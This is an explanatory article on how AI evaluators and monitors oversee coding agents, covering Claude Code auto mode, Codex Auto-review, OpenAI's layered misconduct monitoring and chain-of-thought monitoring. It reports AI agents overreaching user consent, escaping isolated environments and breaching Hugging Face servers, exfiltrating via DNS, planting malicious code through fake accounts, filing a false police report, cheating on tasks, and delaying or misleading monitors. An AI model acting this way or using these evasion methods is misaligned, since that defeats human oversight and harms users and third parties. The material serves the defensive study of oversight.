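P(both err) = pq + r·√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

The product *pq* is the chance of joint failure if the errors are independent, and the rest is the effect of correlation. The formula follows directly from the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no events. If the agent errs in 5% of cases and the evaluator in 20%, it gives these results:

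| Correlation *r* | Both err | Share of the agent's errors that the evaluator misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 20% |
| 0.07 | 1.6% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 55% |
| 0.4 | 4.5% | 90% |

At a correlation of about 0.46, the evaluator misses every error the agent makes, so *r* cannot go higher at these error rates. The evaluator is wrong in 20% of cases in every row, so a useful checker and a nearly useless one would get the same score on a test that measures only overall accuracy.

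Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers differed. The 60% figure is not *r*, because it leaves out how often two models are wrong together. Shared mistakes matter most when the evaluator solves the problem itself and compares answers, since it will approve the agent's mistake whenever it makes the same one.

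*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined how a judge's similarity to the model it grades affects its marks. Two accurate models often agree just because both are usually right, so the study measured similarity as agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for the graded model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen 41%.

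Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. They measured similarity using multiple-choice questions, and they do not claim to have shown that similarity causes lenient judging.

Newer models fit the trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with reference labels. Among ten judges built from five small open-weight models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. In a wider group that added three Gemini models, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 within the Gemini family. So on this test, choosing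 a leading model from another developer did not make errors more independent. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one did, with a correlation of 0.07.

Wrong labels could inflate the correlations among leading models' errors. If a benchmark marks the worse answer as better, every accurate judge will disagree with it, and the analysis will count that disagreement as a shared error. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among the small models. But leading models make fewer mistakes, so bad labels could account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

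A weaker evaluator might still be worth having if its errors correlate less with the agent's. Suppose an agent errs in 5% of cases, and its errors correlate with an evaluator's as much as a leading model's did in this study. An evaluator from another leading developer, with the group's average accuracy of 89% and a correlation of 0.42, would miss about 68% of the agent's errors. A small open-weight evaluator, with 66% accuracy and a correlation of 0.07, would miss about 48%. But it would also wrongly flag a third of the agent's good work, against 8% for the stronger evaluator. This is only an illustration, because Hossain and colleagues correlated the errors of two judges, and an agent's mistakes in doing a task may follow a different pattern.

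Using a different kind of model as the checker does not guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with cheaper, specialised decision models from two vendors. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialised models. The cause is uncertain. Shared training data could explain the pattern, as could unwritten marking conventions that no model could have known.

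### Does a different model catch more?

Low correlation is useful only if it leads the evaluator to catch more errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, logic and factual questions. Every checker saw only the problem and the answer, even when the answer was its own, so the comparison separates the effect of different weights from that of a fresh context. The researchers calculated how much accuracy would rise if a model kept answering until the checker accepted an answer. The gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger when the checker was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. The gains shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

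Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. This contrast may be partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Strong models also have less room to improve by checking themselves. Qwen3, one of the newer families, already showed signs of checking its work in 96% of its answers, compared with 1% to 2% for older families, so another pass by the same model may have added little.

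These results fit with those of Hossain and colleagues better than they seem to. They had models judge existing answers, so they did not test the problem of a model grading its own work. A model from another developer can avoid that problem even if its errors on those answers are just as correlated.

Most AI review of AI-written code stays within one product. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that AI agents had written and AI tools had reviewed. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 of them, a different product reviewed 45,269, and some received both kinds of review. Of the four reviewers that could be compared, three left 58% to 65% more comments on their own product's pull requests than on those of other products, whereas we might expect fewer if products were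 lenient towards their own work. Copilot, for example, averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex, left about the same number on both.

The extra comments came mainly from a minority of pull requests that had very many, and the two groups may differ in size, language and type of project. Nobody had labelled the defects in the code, so more comments do not necessarily mean more errors caught. One product may run several models and two products may share one, so "same product" does not mean "same model". The study shows no sign of rubber-stamping, but it cannot show whether code authors and reviewers share blind spots.

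### The price of a second system

A separate evaluator takes time, and a more elaborate one is not necessarily better. Farrag compared a single fresh reviewer with Google's five-stage version of the goldfish review, neither of which was given the conversation. The single reviewer found 50% of the planted defects and typically took just under 2 minutes, while the five-stage version found 45% and typically took 9 minutes. Three single reviews pooled together found 54% in less time than the five-stage version, but gave the developer about 69 findings to read, counting duplicates.

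Whether the delay matters depends on when the review happens. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that Copilot's first review on GitHub typically arrived about 18 minutes after a pull request opened. That may be acceptable for code waiting to be merged, but an agent that had to wait that long before each command would be unusable.

The evaluator is also a second system to maintain. The developer has to update its instructions when the rules change, and measure its miss rate again for each new version of the agent, which may make different mistakes. If the evaluator is another company's model, the developer usually has to send that company the code or data under review and depend on it to keep the model available.

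An evaluator can recover some of the lost context by investigating. OpenAI reports that its code reviewer found more real problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code. But such a reviewer is also an agent, and while investigating it may read the same malicious text that misled the first agent. OpenAI also chose to let the reviewer miss some problems in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a system that is slow or noisy.

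## An evaluator that approves each action before it runs

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before running most commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention. Others turned the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

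*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, suggests that users may repeatedly approve an agent's actions because of fatigue and pressure to deliver, not necessarily because they trust it. Claude Code's auto mode, now the default, gives the approval decision to a second model, which acts as an evaluator and can block actions. Anthropic calls this model a classifier.

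### One command, step by step

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some stored only on the user's computer and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent looks through the project and proposes a command that would delete a dozen branches from the server.

1. Claude Code first checks whether the action needs a review at all. Reading and searching files changes nothing, so those actions are on an allowlist and run at once. Edits inside the project folder also run, because the user can inspect them later through version control. The deletion command fits neither group, so it goes to the evaluator.
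2. The evaluator reads the record of the session and answers with a single token, either to block or to allow. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately, but this one does not.
3. The evaluator then reads the same text again, with a new final instruction to reason carefully. It compares the command with more than 20 rules about what to block, looks for exceptions and considers what the user authorised. The deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches, so it blocks the command.
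4. The agent receives the denial, along with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. It might delete only the local branches or ask the user which others to remove.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

The last step requires a user to be present. At launch, Claude Code ended an unattended session when it reached either limit. In the current version, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. This gives an unattended agent more chances to propose an action that the evaluator wrongly approves.

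Users can also write their own rules, which usually take effect before the evaluator checks an action. Some of these rules would let almost any action skip the evaluator. For example, a rule that allows every Python command would allow a program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. Auto mode suspends such rules until the user leaves it.

The evaluator ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so it is often a smaller model than the agent, for instance when the agent runs on Opus 5. If the agent also runs on Sonnet 5, auto mode has the same model review each action in a fresh context. Anthropic's published error rates do not separate these two cases.

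### Why the evaluator does not read the agent's explanations

The evaluator sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other actions the agent proposes. Claude Code removes everything the agent writes about those actions. Otherwise that text could include a claim that the user had already approved a deletion, or that a file was certainly the agent's own, and the evaluator might accept it. Claude Code also removes what the tools return, so that instructions hidden in webpages and files don't reach the evaluator.

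Anthropic also tried giving the evaluator other combinations of inputs, but reports no figures for them. When the evaluator also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on real cases of overreach. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own framing. When the evaluator read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

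Removing the tool results often leaves the evaluator unable to determine where a detail came from. Suppose the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name. The evaluator cannot distinguish whether the agent found the name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

Anthropic has since restored some of the missing context without using the agent's account of events. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks whether any exists and passes the result to the evaluator. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. The evaluator now also reads the project's file of standing instructions.

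Relying on the user's messages causes two further problems. In a long session, Claude Code may shorten the earlier conversation to save space, which can remove an instruction such as "don't push". Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule. The other problem arises when the agent hands part of its task to a subagent, a second agent that works under its direction. The first agent's instructions then appear where the user's would normally be, so anything they contain would seem authorised to the evaluator. The evaluator therefore checks the instructions before the subagent starts, while it can still compare them with what the user asked for.

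### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the launch version on three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

| | False-alarm rate, ordinary work | Miss rate, real overreach | Miss rate, artificial data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
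| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can overturn the first stage's flags but can't add new ones, so it lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate. It removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also approves about 11% of the overreaching actions that the first stage had caught.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 20 of them are dangerous. At the measured rates, the first stage alone would stop about 19 of the dangerous actions, but it would also block nearly 850 harmless ones. Anthropic adds the second stage to reduce those wrong refusals. Together, the two stages block only about 40 harmless actions, but they stop about 17 dangerous ones and let three through.

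Even with both stages, most blocks in this example are mistakes, because only 17 of the 57 blocked actions were dangerous. If there had been two dangerous actions instead of 20, only about 4% of the blocks would have been correct. This many wrong blocks would be intolerable if each one interrupted a person. In auto mode, the agent usually needs only one retry after a wrong block. Claude Code notifies the user of each block, but stops to ask for a decision only if blocks accumulate.

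The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4%, because it comes from only 52 cases. Even with a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also wasn't random. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so it excludes any overreach that nobody noticed.

### Seeing the danger but misreading consent

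In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the evaluator had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The evaluator identifies that this could destroy colleagues' work, but treats the user's request as permission. It can make the same mistake when the user has approved one similar action earlier.

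Knowing more about commands will not necessarily help a more capable evaluator avoid this mistake, because the difficulty is in deciding how much a person meant to permit. Anthropic tried changing the evaluator's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. To give consent under the current documentation, the user has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. Saying "you can force-push", which means overwriting a branch's history, is not enough unless the user also names the branch.

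Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the launch version on requests with a deliberately vague scope. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance work, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stored files. For each prompt, a fixed policy defined which items the agent could touch. In one prompt, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", while similar jobs belonging to other people or other tickets are listed next to it.

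The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond the user's authority, and 115 of them ran, a miss rate of 81%. Of those 115 actions, 51 were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode does not send to the evaluator, so a better evaluator would not have stopped them. In the test environment, the lists of jobs and stored files were files in that folder, and when the agent could not find the proper command for deleting an item, it often edited the list directly.

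Among the actions it reviewed, the evaluator still missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. It blocked more of both kinds when the prompt concerned a production system rather than a test system. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because their prompts place permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which ordinary work rarely does. They used a Claude model to label the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50.

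The agent in this test ran on Sonnet 4.6, the model Anthropic used for the evaluator at launch, so the evaluator probably differed from the agent only in having a new conversation and a narrower job. A different model might have interpreted the user's words differently, but Ji and colleagues did not test one.

### Compared with human approval

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the user would otherwise do. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission requests, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. Its later figures suggest that careful reviewers are uncommon. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. Users do read some of what Claude shows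 them, since they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

The same announcement describes a controlled comparison with 1,053 professional testers. They worked on code in a test environment, knowing they were part of a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

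The published counts also show how often the two agreed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

A person who approves requests as the testers did adds little as a second check, since adding their refusals to auto mode's would have stopped only six more commands. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. They tended to make errors on the same commands as the evaluator, probably because some commands were harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

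The study has several limits. Anthropic commissioned it and sells the product that performed better. Each session contained a single planted command, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment. The command was clearly dangerous, so the study measured attention more than the harder judgement about consent, where the evaluator tends to fail. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the comparison.

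Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so those using auto mode may have been doing different kinds of work.

An independent study found that people can do much better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided whether to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of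 the overreach.

Fatigue explains only part of the gap between the two studies. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, but even 17% is far below what Yan's participants achieved. Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the data involved, whereas a developer often has to work out what a command will do. The actions were also very different, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help. In the individual-approval group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

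In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and passed the doubtful ones to the participant. It flagged all seven overreaching actions and three of the 11 necessary ones. The participants then blocked only 53.9% of the overreach and approved the rest. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions that the task required. An evaluator's catch rate in a test can therefore overstate the protection it provides when a person makes the final decision.

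Yan's third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked about 40% of the overreach, less than either of the other groups. They set 81% of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until a request came, and then approved most of the requests.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who tires with each request and finds that asking too often can make a system less safe. The result comes from a model rather than a study of real reviewers, but it supports auto mode's design, which returns most denials to the agent and asks the user to decide only after several denials.

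### Codex and Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and blocks access to the network. It can edit the project and run local programs without asking anyone, but it has to request permission to do anything outside those limits, such as contacting a website or writing to another folder. Auto-review sends that request to a second agent instead of to the user.

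The reviewer reads more than the evaluator in auto mode does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it typically sees the user's messages, the agent's visible progress updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the proposed action. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. The main thing it does not see is the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can therefore check where a job number came from, but it may also read an attacker's text or a misleading explanation from the agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands the user had not authorised.

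In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without going to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

In a sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. This figure measures how rarely Auto-review blocks requests that users would approve. It is weak evidence of safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Users often approve requests without much thought, so the reviewer may have been right to reject some of these requests.

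OpenAI tested the reviewer's safety on artificial cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions that followed a prompt injection. The second figure covers only attacks that run hostile code or send data out. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers it to 90.2%, although OpenAI says that researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the missed cases were not serious enough to block. These rates can't be used to rank Auto-review against auto mode, because the two companies tested on different actions.

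After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result in another way. It interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees can approve one refused action for a single retry, which the reviewer still checks.

Auto-review uses the sandbox to determine which actions are reviewed, so an agent can damage files inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it, much as an agent in auto mode can edit project files freely. Trębacz and colleagues also say that the reviewer does not defend against an agent that hides its intentions, because such an agent could make a harmful request look routine.

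The sandbox and the reviewer can't help if the user turns them off. In July 2026, after reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when both were off (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model had mistakenly deleted the user's home folder while setting up a temporary one.

### Separating the evaluator's contribution from the agent's

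A prompt injection against a coding agent can fail because the agent ignores the hidden instruction, or because the agent obeys it and proposes a harmful action that the evaluator then blocks. A low rate of successful attacks does not show which of these happened. To find out, testers have to run the same attacks with the evaluator turned off.

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to run such a test in July 2026. The company wrote 72 scenarios in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and ran each ten times. An attack succeeded if it would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic reports these success rates.

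| Agent | Protections off | Evaluator on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

Auto-review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 69%. Auto mode cut them to zero on the Claude models, but only 0.09% of attacks had succeeded without it. That is about two in 2,160 attempts, if the average covers Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Almost all the resistance that the test found in Claude Code came from the agents themselves, so the test provides very little evidence about how good auto mode's evaluator is.

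The fall from 19.03% to 5.83% reflects the combined effect of the reviewer and the sandbox, because turning the protections off in Codex removes both. Auto mode likewise has a second component, a probe that scans incoming material for suspicious instructions and warns the agent before it reads them.

Other features of the test make it a poor way to rank the two products. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and nobody knows how well such attacks work on another developer's model. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting and the Claude models at a high one. All the models used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, which lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser tools. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

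Zero successes in 720 attempts per model is weaker evidence than it might suggest, because the attempts repeat the same 72 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, a model that resisted all 72 could still be vulnerable to about 4% of new scenarios of the same kind. Real attackers can also adapt to the defence. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time.

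Testing the evaluator by itself requires harmful actions that occur whether or not the agent was fooled. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The evaluator at first missed 12% of them. The miss rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved evaluator caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find the evaluator's weaknesses, so the 7% is not an estimate of its miss rate in ordinary use.

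## An evaluator that reads whole sessions

An evaluator that approves actions one at a time can miss harm that several actions cause together. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's own report, describes an agent that tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. The agent registered accounts through an anonymising network, opened a pull request that hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve the change. Developers routinely register accounts, propose fixes and approve changes, so an evaluator can recognise the approval as suspicious only if it knows that the same agent controls both accounts.

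Reviewing the whole session can supply that knowledge, though often too late to prevent the harm. Diario TI (2026) reports that a Claude model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, more than ten weeks later.

### OpenAI's four layers

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described how it looks for misconduct by its most capable models during training, testing and use inside the company. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) and NDTV Profit, the system has four layers. The early layers use little computing power, and the later ones use more on fewer cases.

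1. Probes look for worrying patterns in the agent's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. OpenAI sets these small classifiers to flag generously. It also passes on a random 5% of the traffic that they do not flag.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, its tool use and its chain of thought, which is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts.
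3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that need a person to intervene, and another looks for behaviour worth studying.
4. For sensitive work, such as training runs and internal use of Codex, a further investigation compares the session with network logs and other system records before deciding whether to alert someone.

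A probe is less separate from the agent than a second model is, because it takes its input from the agent's own network. It therefore depends on how that network represents what the agent is doing. If the network does not represent an action as harmful, the probe may have no sign of harm to detect. The probe's advantage is that it does not rely on the agent's written account.

OpenAI is still assessing whether probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, so it adds the random sample. If the probes miss one kind completely, each instance still has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. The chance that at least one of *n* instances reaches it is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 51% for 14 instances and 90% for 45. The sample can therefore reveal a recurring problem, but it will usually miss a single disastrous action. Internal Codex traffic and training runs of the most advanced models go directly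 to the reviewer without passing through the probes.

The reviewer is a second model that sees the same context the agent had when it acted. This lets it follow the agent's reasoning, but that reasoning can also mislead it. OpenAI found that reviewers based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases of misconduct than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, but it had tuned the instructions for Sol and published no detection rates. OpenAI keeps the reviewer's verdicts out of the agent's training reward so that the agent does not learn to hide its misconduct.

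Network logs add evidence from a source other than the agent. An agent can omit a connection to an outside server from its account of a task, but the log will normally still show it.

### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, agents running on an internal OpenAI model got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They coordinated through an improvised message board, ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and obtained credentials. OpenAI had not switched on its misconduct monitors for these tests.

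OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. Diario TI reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident.

The replay suggests that switching on the current monitors would have made a difference in July. It is weak evidence about incidents that nobody has seen yet, because OpenAI knew what the agents had done when it strengthened the system, and one case is not enough to estimate a miss rate. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, and no outside group has published a check of the result.

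An early alert helps only if someone can act on it. Because of false alarms, OpenAI doesn't page people around the clock for all work. Alerts from its most advanced training runs can page someone at any hour, but other alerts reach people only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. The Hugging Face incident began in an evaluation, so under these rules a similar warning on a Friday evening might wait until Monday, well over 30 hours later. OpenAI can pause some workloads automatically, and it is developing a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

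A live case from September is better evidence than the replay because nobody had scripted the behaviour. During a training run, a model used DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The case is still limited evidence, because it was another escape to the internet, which OpenAI had just prepared for, and because a company is more likely to know about the cases its monitors catch than about those they miss.

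### How much the evaluators see

OpenAI's earlier system, from March 2026, used a leading reasoning model to review internal coding sessions after they ended. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* compares it with Anthropic's system and notes that a risk score may arrive after a colleague has merged the agent's code. The October system includes more kinds of work and gives the strictest coverage to models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

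| | OpenAI, March 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | One leading reasoning model | Probes, a reviewer model and investigating agents | Models weaker than those they watch |
| Speed | Review about 30 minutes later | Urgent alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes | Review after the session, with human review days behind |
| Coverage | About 99.9% of internal coding traffic | All training runs, evaluations and tool use by Astra-class models, and all internal Codex traffic | Most high-risk internal use, with some traffic sampled at 0.2% |

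The 15 minutes in the table are counted from the first alert to a person, not from the agent's action. Until recently, the delay before that alert could be much longer. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that an agent could postpone its review by continuing to work. OpenAI now reviews its most advanced training runs and internal Codex sessions at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

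The two organisations also found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI gave its 99.9% figure for an earlier period, so the finding does not directly contradict it, but a developer's estimate of its own coverage can evidently be wrong or go out of date. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the gaps.

Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.6 to review all the output that models produce with extended thinking in common agent set-ups. It sampled only 0.2% of some other traffic, which, according to Diario TI, included the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. At that rate, a kind of misconduct would have to occur about 1,150 times before the evaluator had a 90% chance of seeing it once, and a better evaluator could not have changed that. Outside reviewers also found other areas with little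 coverage and easy ways to turn the monitoring off.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended this after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. Human review remains a bottleneck, with Help Net Security reporting that Anthropic's reviewers got through roughly 30 summaries a week. Google DeepMind tried an evaluator on about a million coding tasks and says that most of the events the evaluator flagged were misunderstandings or excessive zeal, with no hostile intent.

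### Actions, reasoning or excerpts

Reading an agent's chain of thought may reveal a plan that its actions leave unclear. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models about to cheat on coding tasks often said so in their reasoning, with phrases as plain as "Let's hack". A second model could read the reasoning and flag the cheating.

But the reasoning can also persuade the evaluator not to flag an action. In an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, METR found that the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. This is a single incident, and without a false-alarm rate we can't tell whether hiding the reasoning also made the monitor flag more harmless actions.

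Controlled tests give a fuller picture. Researchers gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a harmful side task as well. Evaluators then scored the sessions for suspicion after reading one of four things:

- the actions alone;
- the chain of thought alone;
- the actions and the chain of thought together;
- excerpts, which one model had picked out of the full record for a second model to score alongside a description of the task.

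The researchers tried eight combinations of evaluator and test environment. In seven of them, the evaluator did better with some partial version of the record than with the full one. Reading only the actions gave the worst results in five combinations and the best in none. The reasoning was therefore useful, but evaluators usually did better with only part of it.

Excerpts helped most on short coding tasks. When GPT-4.1-mini both chose and scored the excerpts, it caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the next-best method, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the stronger GPT-4.1 did the scoring instead, the gain rose to 31.5 points. This added little cost because GPT-4.1 read only a small part of each session.

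The transcripts suggest why. Agents were often open about the side task and sometimes quoted it in their reasoning. The evaluator took this openness as a sign that the user had asked for the task, even though it could read the user's instructions, which did not include it. A model that sees only excerpts reads less of the agent's justification and can more easily notice that the user didn't ask for the task. The method fails if the first model accepts the justification and leaves the incriminating passages out of the excerpts, which happened relatively often in the longer personal-assistant tasks.

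These results partly support Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the evaluator in auto mode, although evaluators that saw only the agent's actions did poorly here. Most of the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now old, and the sessions were only 1,000 to 40,000 tokens long.

A separate model can also rewrite the record in shorter form, which avoids relying on the agent's own summary. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each session into a "ledger", a chronological account of what the agent did, to whom and with what result. This model did not judge whether any of it was acceptable. A second copy of the model then checked the ledger against a rule that the first copy had not been given.

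Checking some of the rules required facts from several parts of a session. One rule limited total payments to $100, which an agent could exceed through a series of small payments. Another prohibited emails to anyone the user had not mentioned. The researchers tested four such rules on 300 sessions, half of which contained a hidden side task.

| Evaluator | Average AUC, four rules | AUC, email rule | AUC, $100 rule |
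|---|---|---|---|
| 12-billion-parameter model, ledger | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.965 |
| Same model, full session | 0.706 | 0.591 | 0.924 |
| 31-billion-parameter model, full session | 0.713 | 0.630 | 0.986 |

A small model with a good ledger therefore beat a larger one with the full text, mostly because of the email rule. The larger model did better on rules about single actions and, in another set of tests, on rules that required counting orders and adding up amounts. Ledgers also lost evidence from long tool outputs and message contents. Checking eight rules with a ledger took about a fifth of the tokens needed to reread the session for each rule, but checking one rule took slightly more because the model had to write the ledger first. The sessions contained no hidden reasoning, so the study does not show how well a ledger would preserve evidence from a chain of thought.

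### When the reasoning gives less away

A chain of thought is useful to an evaluator only if it is readable and reasonably complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models of the time scored well on both. The researchers warned that the measure does not replace tests on models that are trying to evade an evaluator.

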